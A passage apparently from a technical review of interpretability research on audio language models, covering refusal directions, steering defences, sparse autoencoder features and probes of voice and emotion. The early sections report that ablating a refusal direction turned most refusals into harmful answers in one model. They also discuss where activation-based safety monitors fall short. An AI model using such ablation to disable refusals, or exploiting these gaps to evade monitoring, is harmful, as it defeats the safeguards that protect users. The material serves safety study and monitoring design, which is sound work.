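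Foo and Lee then removed the direction from one place at a time. They tested this on 238 harmful recordings from four categories, such as fraud, that they had not used to compute the direction.

| Removed from Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in G |
|---|---|
| One direction at the adapter's output | −0.013 |
| Sixteen directions at the adapter's output | −0.14 |
| One direction at layer 8 | −0.10 |
| One direction at layer 14 | −2.51 |
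| One direction at layer 16 | −7.10 |
| One direction at layer 17 | −9.19 |
| One direction at layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed G by at most 0.02. Adding the layer-16 component back after removing it restored 95% of the lost margin. Billa's erasure experiment lacked this control.

The adapter matters because the request reaches the text model through it, and replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered G by 4.7. But at that stage a harmful request is still a series of sounds, and there is little reason to expect requests about poison and about fraud to differ from benign ones in the same direction. The result is consistent with the idea that the text layers must extract the speaker's intent before refusal can depend on it. Foo and Lee say they have located where the margin depends on the direction, not where the model computes refusal.

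Foo and Lee found the same contrast between the text model and the audio interface in Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio. In Ultravox, removing the direction changed G by −7.69 at layer 20 and by +0.40 at the adapter. The contrast is less informative in DeSTA2.5-Audio because that model also receives a written transcript, which bypasses the audio interface. In a fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, the largest effect was again in the text model, but they computed and tested the direction on the same prompts. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral also refused only 68% and 60% of harmful requests to begin with, below the 70% minimum Foo and Lee had set.

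### How much of the effect is about harm

The harmful prompts were naturally worded requests, while the benign ones came from a fixed set of templates, so the direction could partly reflect this difference in wording. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded benign prompts, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79.

After this large drop, the remaining effect is within the range that an irrelevant direction can produce. Foo and Lee computed directions from two groups of benign prompts, which shouldn't have much to do with refusal. These eight directions changed G by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89. Foo and Lee therefore call their direction "refusal-linked" and don't claim that it represents harmfulness. The location of the effect is better supported than its size, since with natural benign prompts the effect at layer 16 was still about sixty times the effect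 at layer 8.

The first token is also an imperfect guide to the full reply. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of G agreed with a judgement of the full reply in 81% of 180 cases. Agreement was 97% when G was above 3 or below −3. It was only 70% for harmful requests after the removal, when most values of G were close to zero.

In other models, a large change in the margin G often left the reply unchanged. Removing the direction lowered G by 5.6 to 7.7 in Qwen2.5-Omni, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started with higher margins, so refusal may have remained the more likely opening.

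### From text to speech and back

To test whether refusal directions transfer between speech and text, Foo and Lee gave the same prompts in writing to Qwen2.5-Omni's text model and computed a second direction at layer 16. They then removed the text direction while the model processed speech, and the speech direction while it processed text.

On speech, removing the refusal direction found on text had 99% of the effect of removing the one found on speech. On text, removing the speech direction had only 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76.

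A simple example with two numbers explains most of why a direction with a similarity of 0.76 can have 99% of the effect, and why this fails when the two directions are swapped. Suppose that only the first number affects refusal, and that the text direction is (1, 0). The speech direction is (0.76, 0.65), where the second number reflects some difference between the recordings that later layers don't use.

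- A harmful recording has the state (7.6, 6.5), which lies exactly along the speech direction. Removing the speech direction leaves (0, 0), and removing the text direction leaves (0, 6.5). Both lower the first number by 7.6, so the ratio is 1.
- A harmful written prompt has the state (10, 0). Removing the text direction lowers the first number by 10. Removing the speech direction lowers it by only 5.8, so the ratio is 0.58.

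The measured ratios were 0.99 and 0.73, so this explanation is too simple for the second case. But it shows how the text direction could isolate refusal better than the speech direction does. Nobody has checked whether the rest of the speech direction affects refusal.

The transfer could also depend on shared wording, because every recording was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt. Foo and Lee tested the speech direction on 47 recordings of heavily reworded prompts, and it kept 75% of its effect, so shared wording explains at most some of the effect. The model may still turn the speech into an internal transcript and apply its usual text mechanism to that, which would explain the transfer.

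The templates are a bigger worry. The written and spoken prompts used the same ones, so a direction that partly detects templates would also transfer. Foo and Lee give no transfer figures for natural benign prompts.

Their results also cover only requests whose words are harmful. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that models refuse such requests about as often in speech as in text, but often answer as usual when the risk comes from who is speaking or where they are. There is no obvious reason to expect a direction computed from written prompts to respond to cues outside the words, such as a child's voice.

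### What a monitor can conclude

A developer might monitor a model by computing h · r for each request and raising an alarm when it is high. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this would separate the harmful recordings from the benign ones almost perfectly. At every layer tested, including layer 8, a random harmful recording scored higher than a random benign one at least 99.7% of the time. The templates probably made the two groups easier to separate.

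But removing the direction at layer 8 had only about one-seventieth the effect of removing it at layer 16. So a high score at layer 8 shows that the contrast is readable there, though it doesn't show that the model's refusal depends on that direction at that layer.

The early layers may still matter. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, G fell by 6.01, or 85% of the effect at layer 16. Later layers may rebuild the direction when it is missing from only one layer. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so we can't tell from this test how much layers 8 to 14 contribute.

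Even in text models, recognising a harmful request is different from predicting the reply. In one example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused a violent request. A probe for harmful requests correctly scored it 0.998, and a probe for unsafe replies correctly scored it 0.069. The researchers had trained the second probe on how the model replied. Among harmful requests alone, it ranked a request that led to an unsafe reply above one that led to a safe reply 97% of the time. A monitor can therefore predict behaviour from the prompt, but its developers have to train and test it on behaviour.

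Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, found that further training on harmless recordings could weaken refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. As refusal weakened, the component along the refusal direction, which normally rises sharply between layers 20 and 26, also fell. They conclude that the models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it. If so, a monitor that only detects harmful requests would miss the change.

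The evidence that the model still detected harm is indirect. Because the audio encoder stayed frozen, the text model received the same information, but it may not have recognised that information as harmful. The refusal direction is also unreliable, because it comes from comparing refused prompts with answered ones, and Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one of the 520 prompts.

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a direction, and a threshold set on text may not work on speech. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini applied text refusal directions to images in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both had a large component along the direction, and strengthening that component at one layer made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Subtracting the average state for images of random colours separated safe from unsafe images much better.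 Speech may need a similar correction, because Hsu and colleagues found a consistent difference between the states for typed and spoken questions in Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee's ranking test wouldn't reveal such a shift, because it compares recordings only with other recordings.

### Why SARSteer seems to disagree

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) concluded in *SARSteer*, a defence first posted in October 2025, that steering vectors computed from text work and those computed from speech don't. This appears to contradict the idea that speech yields a usable direction. Much of the disagreement comes from what they subtracted and how they used the result.

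| | Subtraction | Operation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foo and Lee | Harmful minus benign requests | Remove at one layer | First token |
| SARSteer, speech vectors | Safe minus harmful requests, or refused minus answered ones | Add at each layer | Full reply |
| SARSteer, text vector | Spoken request with a typed refusal minus the same request without it | Add at each layer | Full reply |

Both speech vectors made harmful answers more common in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. We would expect this of the safe-minus-harmful vector from Foo and Lee's results, because it has the opposite sign to their direction. Adding their speech direction to benign requests in Qwen2.5-Omni raised the refusal margin by 7.24. So the vectors' failure in the other two models doesn't show that speech directions are noise.

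The results for the refused-minus-answered vector are harder to explain. The vector should point towards refusal, but on the main test it made harmful answers more common in four models. It made them less common in Voxtral and in the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which has had no instruction training. The vector was computed from 100 harmful recordings, and the refused requests were not the same as the answered ones, so it may partly reflect differences in their subjects.

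Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the way speech is represented. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and safe recordings are far apart in every layer, while written versions overlap in the early layers. CKA between the harmful and safe versions was 0.06 for speech and 0.67 for text. But the vector is a difference between two averages, which doesn't require the groups to overlap, so it isn't clear why separation would make it useless.

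The text vector, which comes from adding the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that" to a spoken request, worked much better. In Qwen2-Audio, it reduced harmful answers from 51.6% to 10.8% on the main test, after the researchers removed the components that vary most among safe requests. But the vector captures the effect of a written refusal, so this result doesn't show whether a direction from written requests applies to spoken ones.

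Transfer could also depend on the model. Foo and Lee tested it only in Qwen2.5-Omni, where speech and text representations match well in the middle layers. They match poorly in the middle layers of Qwen2-Audio, so a text direction might have much less effect on speech there.

An outside test suggests that SARSteer's success also varies between models. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models that received harmful requests as text with audio. Harmful answers fell from 23.2% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 60.2% to 33.4% in MiniCPM-o, but barely changed in VITA-1.5, from 22.0% to 21.8%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.3% to 59.3%. On a different set of prompts, Lin and colleagues had found that the same model refused fewer than 1% of benign requests with SARSteer.

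Yu and colleagues' own method provides separate evidence that text and speech share part of the refusal mechanism. They looked for neurons in the text model that were important for harmful requests but not for benign ones, and kept those that met this condition for text, images and audio. Tripling these neurons' activity, without any training, reduced harmful answers to the text-and-audio requests from 23.2% to 8.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 22.0% to 3.2% in VITA-1.5. In another experiment, they trained the model to refuse by updating only the shared neurons. Averaged over all types of input, harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 29.1% to 4.6%, but only to 21.0% when they updated randomly chosen neurons instead.

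## Features shared by speech and text and features that are not

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without deciding in advance what to look for, as they must when they compute a refusal direction. The autoencoder splits each hidden state into a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. If the hidden states come from both text and speech, researchers can also check whether a feature is active on both.

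### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder gives every feature an activation, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state h from those activations:

f = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to minimise the error ‖h − ĥ‖², while the language model stays frozen.

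In a simple example, the hidden state is (4, 3) and four features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and there are no biases, the activations are 4, 3, 5 and 0. With k = 1, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). The first two features could also rebuild this state, but both would have to be active.

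The limit on active features pushes training towards directions that recur in the data, such as one for laughter, but the error term doesn't require these directions to be understandable to people. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, examined seven audio encoders with sparse autoencoders and with transcoders, which use sparse features to predict the next layer. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variation in that layer, but the researchers stress that accurate prediction doesn't make the features interpretable.

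### A dictionary for CosyVoice3

Koriagin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech model. Each sequence in the model starts with text, which contains the words to say and can also describe the voice, and continues with speech tokens. The hidden states have 896 dimensions, and each dictionary has 16,384 features, about 18 per dimension. They trained the autoencoders on about 250 million tokens.

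The researchers used BatchTopK, which limits active features to an average of 50 per token across a whole batch. For 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 largest activations, so one token may have 70 active features and another 30.

Each feature was tagged as text, audio or mixed, depending on where its 20 strongest activations occurred. At layer 20, one text feature responds to the word "British" in descriptions of an accent, and another to four-digit years. The audio features include one for the consonant /k/ and one for laughter. One mixed feature responds to the word "middle" in both writing and speech, and another to stutters and false starts in both.

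Mixed features peak at 47.3% of the dictionary at layer 12 and fall to 4.1% at layer 20, where most features are audio features. In the last layer, 83.1% of features are text features.

The peak at layer 12 resembles the middle layers of interleaved models, where speech positions favour text tokens. But CosyVoice3 has the word "middle" in its prompt before it generates the speech for it, so attention can copy information about the word to the speech positions. An interleaved model processing speech input has to identify the word from its sound. A mixed feature in CosyVoice3 is therefore not evidence of implicit transcription.

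### What the tag measures

The tag depends partly on how much of the data is speech. If each word takes one text token and ten speech tokens, speech fills 91% of the positions. Now imagine a feature that is active equally often and equally strongly on both. The chance that all 20 of its strongest activations fall on speech is:

(10/11)^20 ≈ 0.15

Even if a single text position were enough to tag a feature as mixed, 15% of perfectly shared features would be tagged as audio. If the rule required at least four positions of each kind, about 90% would be tagged as audio. With equal numbers of text and speech positions, either rule would tag nearly all perfectly shared features as mixed.

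Activation strength can also make a shared feature look like an audio feature. If a feature is active on thousands of text positions and thousands of speech positions, but slightly stronger on speech, its 20 strongest activations could all be speech. Longer hidden-state vectors generally produce larger activations, so if speech vectors grow faster than text vectors with depth, shared features will look increasingly like audio features in deeper layers. The fall from 47.3% to 4.1% could partly reflect this, unless the researchers rescaled the states first. The share of speech positions can't explain the fall if the data were the same at both layers.

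A tag based on rates would avoid both problems. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) sorts features by how often they are active in speech, music and environmental sounds, with a separate rate for each. Applied to CosyVoice3, this method would count a feature that is active on 2% of text positions and 2% of speech positions as shared, regardless of how many positions of each kind there were.

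### The last layer

In the interleaved models that Sternberg and colleagues studied, the last layers return to speech tokens. This seems to conflict with the finding that the last layer of CosyVoice3, which also produces speech, consists mostly of text features.

Modality mass is calculated from logit-lens probabilities at speech positions, while Koriagin and colleagues counted dictionary features over the whole sequence. Suppose 830 of a dictionary's 1,000 features are active only on text and 170 only on speech. At every speech position, 50 of those 170 could be active and the model could predict a speech token with near certainty. The logit lens would then show only speech tokens at those positions, even though 83% of the dictionary's features are text features.

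This removes the contradiction with interleaved models, but it doesn't explain why CosyVoice3's features switch from mostly audio to mostly text within a few layers. Koriagin and colleagues note that shorter sequences are a possible cause. Because the text comes first, cutting a sequence short removes speech. A sequence with 20 text tokens and 200 speech tokens is 91% speech, but its first 60 tokens are only 67% speech. A dictionary trained on shortened sequences is likely to learn more text features, and the 20 strongest activations are more likely to include text. But speech is still the majority in this example, so shortening alone would produce 83% text features only if the sequences were very short.

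The switch may also be real. In a text-to-speech model, predictions at text positions usually go unused, so the last layer could still hold a lot of detail about individual words there. Repeating the count with equal numbers of text and speech positions at every layer would help show whether the switch is real, as would measuring how much of the activity at speech positions comes from features tagged as text.

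### One concept, two features

Speech and text may share many concepts even when there are few mixed features. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that in models that map images and text into one space, the same concept often has a somewhat different direction for each, so it activates one feature for images and another for text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) also describes a bias in ordinary sparse autoencoders towards dictionaries with separate features for each modality.

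The speech and text refusal directions in Qwen2.5-Omni have a cosine similarity of 0.76, which shows why this could happen with speech. A single feature halfway between them would capture (1 + 0.76) / 2 = 88% of the squared length of each. Two separate features would capture all of it, and each token would still need only one active feature. Training therefore favors two features if the sparse autoencoder's dictionary has room for them. One would be tagged as text and the other as audio, with neither tagged as shared, even though removing the text direction also weakens refusal of spoken requests.

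Researchers could also mistake a speech feature and a text feature for one shared feature because they have the same label. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that two features with the same label can have different directions or different effects on the model. To match features between speech and text, researchers would therefore have to compare the features' directions as well as their labels, and test how changing each feature affects the model.

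Lee and colleagues train a separate dictionary for each kind of input and match the features afterwards. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead divides the features of a speech encoder during training, with one group for linguistic information and another for paralinguistic information. It trains the dictionary together with classifiers for both kinds of task, so the division partly reflects the labels that the researchers supplied.

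### Labelling features by machine

Because 16,384 features are too many to inspect by hand, Koriagin and colleagues had a model that accepts both text and audio write a one-sentence description of each. For text, they gave the model passages with the active token marked. For audio, they gave it one-second clips with the relevant moment near the middle, along with contrast clips from unrelated features.

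To test a description, the researchers gave the model new examples and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how clearly each one matched. They summarised the ratings as an AUROC, the chance that an example that activates the feature is rated higher than one that doesn't (0.5 for guessing).

| Tag | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 |
| Audio | 0.653 |
| Mixed | 0.558 |

The score for mixed features is close to what guessing would get. Some mixed features are clear, like the one for "middle", but many seem to combine unrelated properties of text and speech. So we can't read the 47.3% at layer 12 as the share of concepts that speech and text have in common.

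The audio score could be lower even if audio features are as coherent as text features. The evidence for text marks the exact token, while a one-second audio clip covers 25 speech tokens at a common rate. The labelling model may also be bad at distinguishing similar sounds. The same model writes and tests the descriptions, so if it can't distinguish /k/ from /t/, it will probably write a vague description and then rate the new clips badly too. A different scorer, or human listeners, would help to separate problems with the features from problems with the labeller.

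Aparin and colleagues used a captioning model trained mainly on music and everyday sounds to label features. It gave some features good labels, such as "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", but it described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking".

They had more success with phonemes when they aligned recordings with transcripts instead of using captions. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. At least one active feature had the right label in 92% of test frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This is a generous test, because about 50 features are active in each frame and only one has to match.

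### Naming features in Qwen2-Audio

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, developed a naming method for Qwen2-Audio. They trained dictionaries on layers 5, 16 and 26 with everyday sounds and acted emotional speech, allowing 250 active features per token. The main dictionary has eight features per dimension. To find the clips that best represent a feature, they multiply its average activation in a clip by its coverage, the proportion of positions on which it is active:

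score = mean activation × coverage

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 at one of ten positions in one clip and 0 at the rest, and an activation of 1 at all ten positions in another. The mean is 1 in both clips, but the scores are 0.1 and 1. The method therefore gives higher scores to features for sustained sounds. This makes sense for rain or a tone of voice, but a feature for a short consonant would score low in almost any clip.

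The researchers then select the 5,000 features whose four best clips resemble each other most, compared with their four worst. An audio model captions the best clips, and a text model summarises what the captions have in common. On a set of everyday sounds, the resulting labels matched the reference labels better (F1 of 0.60) than when clips were chosen by mean activation alone (0.42) or coverage alone (0.45).

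Experts listened to the clips for 50 features and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names based on the model's raw activations. But the names had been produced from those same clips, so the score shows only that they fit each feature's best examples. It doesn't show whether they predict when the feature will be active elsewhere. Koriagin and colleagues' test on new examples is stricter in this respect, so the high rating here doesn't conflict with the low audio AUROC for CosyVoice3.

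Faisal and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's answers. Steering towards "happy" changed 75% of answers about neutral speech to that label, and steering from "female" to "male" changed 61% of answers. Changing raw activations worked in at most 13% of cases. They didn't compare their features with a simple difference between two averages, a more demanding baseline.

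### Steering the generated voice

Increasing the activation of feature j by α adds α times its direction to the hidden state:

h_new = h + α d_j

This is the same operation as steering with a refusal or reasoning direction. Only the source of the direction is different.

Koriagin and colleagues used feature directions in CosyVoice3 to raise the probability of laughter, as judged by a classifier, from 0.02 to 0.79. They could also switch the speaker's perceived gender and change the speaking rate while keeping the words the same. So these directions affect the speech and aren't merely correlated with it.

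A feature labelled "laughter" need not contain everything the model represents about laughter. Koriagin and colleagues trained probes to separate clips of laughter from neutral speech. At layer 20, a probe on the whole dictionary reached an AUROC of 1.000, but a probe on the single best feature reached only 0.695. At layer 16, the best single feature reached 0.929. These scores may be inflated, because the laughter and the neutral speech came from different collections and a probe could partly detect the recording conditions. Even at layer 0, the probe on the raw hidden states reached 0.885.

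It's also unclear how much the dictionary adds to control. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, compared dictionary features with an ordinary difference between averages in another text-to-speech model, IndexTTS2. They trained the dictionary only on speech positions, so its features can't show what speech and text share. For each emotion, they chose the six features that were active in the most emotional utterances but not in neutral versions with the same words and speaker. Twenty listeners rated the results from 0 to 5:

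| Direction | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Six emotion features | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Difference between averages | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six random features | 1.82 | 3.22 |

The emotion features did clearly better than random ones but only slightly better than the simple direction. Their main advantage is that researchers can examine each feature separately, whereas a single direction for anger would mix their effects together. For example, one feature raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the speech louder without noticeably changing its duration.

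A direction for speaking rate can also be found without a dictionary. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) used software to speed up and slow down recordings without changing their pitch. They ran both versions through three text-to-speech models, including CosyVoice2, the predecessor of CosyVoice3, and took the difference between the average hidden states to get the direction v.

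In all three models, a probe could decode the speaking rate from almost any layer, but changing the hidden state affected the rate only in a band of middle layers. A feature from outside that band could therefore track rate clearly and still be useless for changing it.

The way of applying the direction matters as well. Adding the same amount at every step can go wrong because the model continues from its own altered speech, and the changes build up. Verdini and colleagues also tried setting the component along v to a fixed target s*:

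h_new = h + (s* − s) v

Here s is the current component, measured from its value in normal speech. Setting the component changes nothing if the state has already reached the target. With a strong slowing effect, adding the direction made Qwen3-TTS fail to stop in 92% of cases, while setting the component never caused this failure. In CosyVoice2, the word error rate was 55.3% when adding the direction and 16.2% when setting the component, compared with 7.3% for normal output.

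Setting isn't always better than adding. When CosyVoice2 was steered to speak about 25% faster on a public test, setting produced a word error rate of 17.6% and adding produced 4.2%. So a steering experiment may fail because of a poor choice of layer or rule, even when the feature is right.

### Stability across training runs

Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting values can learn different features, so a feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the model. Aparin and colleagues tested this on the encoders of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using 6,144 features per layer, about 50 of them active at a time. They trained the autoencoders on roughly 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

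They compared features by where they are active, using intersection over union:

overlap = positions where both are active / positions where at least one is active

If one feature is active on 80 positions and another on 100, and both are active on 60, the overlap is 60 / 120 = 0.5. A feature counts as matched if its overlap with some feature in the other dictionary is above a threshold.

| HuBERT layer | Matched in a second HuBERT run | Matched in Whisper |
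|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 50 (1%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 95 (2%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 65 (1%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 125 (2%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 180 (3%) |

The paper reports that over half of the features are stable, but in HuBERT this holds only for the later layers. Hardly any features match between HuBERT and Whisper at any layer. Researchers therefore can't assume that a dictionary built for one encoder describes another, even when both represent the same speech sounds.

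### How many features hold one concept

Aparin and colleagues also removed features to see how widely a concept is spread across them. They used recordings of five people pronouncing letters and removed the features most specific to the vowel "A", one after another. Removing 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, almost eliminated "A", but a classifier still recognised the other vowels well until they had removed more than 27%.

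This shows partial separation, but a thousand features is a lot for one vowel. Erasing information about accent took about 2,000. The researchers note that removing concepts such as gender or occupation from text models takes only tens of features. They attribute the difference to redundancy and to the way speech spreads information over many cues. An accent, for example, affects vowels, consonants, rhythm and intonation.

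Recognising a property takes far fewer features than erasing it. Between 10 and 150 features were enough to achieve most of the accuracy on two-class tasks, such as telling clean speech from noisy speech. If researchers remove one accent feature from a speech model and the model's answers don't change, other features may have supplied the same information.

The features can still be useful in groups. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Steering 100 features reduced such false detections from 37% to 11% on average, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

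### Dictionaries for codecs

Codecs are harder to analyse in this way because their vectors are designed to reconstruct sound. Aparin and colleagues left out EnCodec because its features weren't sparse enough. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on it in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, and up to 45% of the features were active at once, compared with below 1% for WavTokenizer.

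Paek and colleagues trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and brightness from all the features together. This avoids having to describe each feature, but it can only find properties that the researchers chose beforehand. The probes identified pitch among 66 notes with 75% to 87% accuracy, but their accuracy for brightness never exceeded 46%. In Ballier and colleagues' test, pitch was much harder to recover from Mimi's tokens. The two results are hard to compare because Paek and colleagues used music, including singing, choral pieces and drums, and worked with the codec's vectors instead of its token numbers. Pitch is probably easier to identify in steady notes than in speech, where it keeps changing.

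*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to individual codec frames to steer a speaker's age, gender and accent. Codec dictionaries, like those for Whisper and HuBERT, describe the audio before it reaches a language model, so they contain no text features to compare with the speech features.

### The missing dictionary

No one seems to have published a dictionary for a model that outputs both text and speech. CosyVoice3 takes text and outputs speech, while Qwen2-Audio takes speech and outputs text. Faisal and colleagues trained on audio clips and didn't test which of their features are also active when the same words are given as text.

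Dictionaries for text models are much more common. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with up to 128,000 features per layer, but none of the seven is an audio model. Researchers could still apply these dictionaries to a speech language model built from one of the seven, and compare which text features activate on spoken and written versions of the same sentences. The reconstruction error on speech would measure how much of the speech state the text dictionary can't express. The written versions would need to go through the speech model too, since further training may have changed how it represents text.

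## What the model keeps of voice, emotion and tone

Besides words, speech carries paralinguistic information such as the speaker's emotion, accent and emphasis. A model whose middle layers represent speech much like text might lose this information before it answers, or might keep it in its hidden states but never use it. Someone reading only the decoded text couldn't tell which had happened.

### Loudness and pitch across the layers

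The simplest check is whether a probe can predict properties of the sound from the model's hidden states. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa fitted linear regressions to predict loudness and pitch from the hidden states of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. Each regression is scored by R², the share of the variation in loudness or pitch that it explains, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Loudness, layer 0 | Loudness, layer 31 | Pitch, layer 0 | Pitch, layer 31 |
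|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Ultravox | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Loudness remains readable to the end of both models, but pitch becomes harder to read, especially in Qwen2-Audio. Billa also tested the last layer of Whisper for comparison, and it scored 0.67 for pitch, so Ultravox seems to lose much of the pitch information before its text model begins.

*VocalGrad* (2026), a benchmark of simple acoustic changes, found a similar split. Volume stayed readable up to the final layers, but pitch and speaking speed became harder to read with depth. In contrast, *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, both loudness and pitch were much harder to read inside the language model than before it. When people in pain read neutral sentences aloud, probes detected the pain best in the first blocks of the audio encoder and steadily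 less well after that, but the information grew stronger with depth when people stated their pain in words.

The speaker's voice still has a large effect on the hidden state at the end of the network. Jo and colleagues compared recordings by the cosine distance between their hidden states. At the output of their language model, with the larger Whisper as encoder, two speakers' recordings of the same line were 90% as far apart as one speaker's recordings of different lines, so changing the speaker moved the hidden state almost as far as changing the words.

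### Erasing loudness and pitch

Billa also erased the two directions that predict loudness and pitch, using the same method and nine layers as in the text erasure. The emotion test was MELD, a set of lines from the television series *Friends*, each labelled with one of seven emotions.

| Erased | Dimensions | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.8% | 43.5% |
| Loudness and pitch | 2 | 37.7% | 25.5% |
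| Random directions | 159 | 18.9% | 19.1% |

Ultravox lost only 3.1 points, and Billa concludes that it barely uses the acoustic information it has. Qwen2-Audio lost 18.0 points, but this doesn't clearly show that it uses the information, because erasing random directions cost 24.4 points in Qwen2-Audio and 21.9 in Ultravox. This control shows that emotion answers are easy to disrupt, but it removes many more dimensions, so it doesn't show that loudness and pitch are irrelevant. Billa advises caution with all the erasure results on MELD.

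In Qwen2-Audio, the erasure also damaged the text information in the hidden states. The share of characters that a probe could recover from them fell by up to 0.25 at layer 8, so some of the 18.0 points may come from lost words. In Ultravox, this share hardly changed.

MELD is also a poor test of whether a model relies on sound, because the words alone reveal much of the emotion. A cascade in which Qwen2.5-7B receives only Whisper's transcript scored 51.8%, higher than either speech model. If a model gets most of its answers from the words, erasing pitch can't lower its score much. Emotion also affects rhythm and voice quality, which this erasure didn't target.

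### Where an attribute becomes readable as a word

Some information about the voice does take the form of text. Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, asked three models about a speaker's gender, language or emotion, or about which animal made a sound. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's emotion is". They applied the logit lens at the last word, where the next token should be the answer, and scored each layer:

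score(ℓ) = share of recordings for which the right label has the highest probability of all the labels at layer ℓ

To summarise where a model settles on an attribute, they averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers with higher scores. With K labels, guessing gives 1/K, and only the part of a score above 1.2/K counts:

s(ℓ) = max(0, score(ℓ) − 1.2/K)

critical layer = Σ s(ℓ) ℓ / Σ s(ℓ)

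With five emotions, the threshold is 0.24. If only layers 28 and 30 exceed it, with scores of 0.34 and 0.44, the critical layer is (0.10 × 28 + 0.20 × 30) / 0.30 = 29.3. The table gives critical layers and the accuracy of the answers, averaged over three prompt formats.

| Model | Gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 23.9 / 85.0% | 26.2 / 91.5% | 28.8 / 33.5% | 27.5 / 18.7% |
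| Qwen-Audio | 25.6 / 67.5% | 28.0 / 88.7% | 30.9 / 43.2% | 29.0 / 68.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24.4 / 86.2% | 28.6 / 90.5% | 29.9 / 64.4% | 28.2 / 88.8% |

Gender becomes readable first and emotion last, close to the end of these models. Yang and colleagues report that attributes with earlier critical layers generally get more accurate answers, possibly because more layers remain to refine them. In the two Qwen models, though, the correlation is significant only when gender is excluded. The correlation could also be an artefact of the measure, because an attribute the model recognises badly will rise above the threshold in only a few late layers.

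They also found that the score rises with depth for recordings the model gets right, but peaks and then falls for those it gets wrong. The difference at the last layer follows from how they sorted the recordings, since they count an answer as right when the right label leads at that layer. The peak is more interesting because it suggests that, for some recordings the model gets wrong, the right label led at an earlier layer.

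Yang and colleagues used this to improve a model without further training. They found the layer with the highest score on the recordings the model answered wrongly, multiplied its hidden state by a constant, and added the result to the hidden state five layers later. This raised DeSTA2's accuracy on animal sounds by a relative 16.3%, or about three percentage points if it started near the 18.7% in the table. They report no other case, and the 16.3% comes from the constant that worked best on the test recordings themselves.

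The model may detect an emotion before the late critical layers, because the logit lens was applied to a word in the written prompt, which can't contain anything about the recording until attention has brought information there. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond to an emotion both in a voice and in a written description, and they report that the models need these neurons to recognise that emotion.

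### From the recording to the answer

When Yang and colleagues stopped the last word of the prompt from attending to the audio, accuracy usually dropped a lot. The models therefore took much of their information about the attribute directly from the audio at the last word, and had not gathered enough of it at earlier words, such as "emotion".

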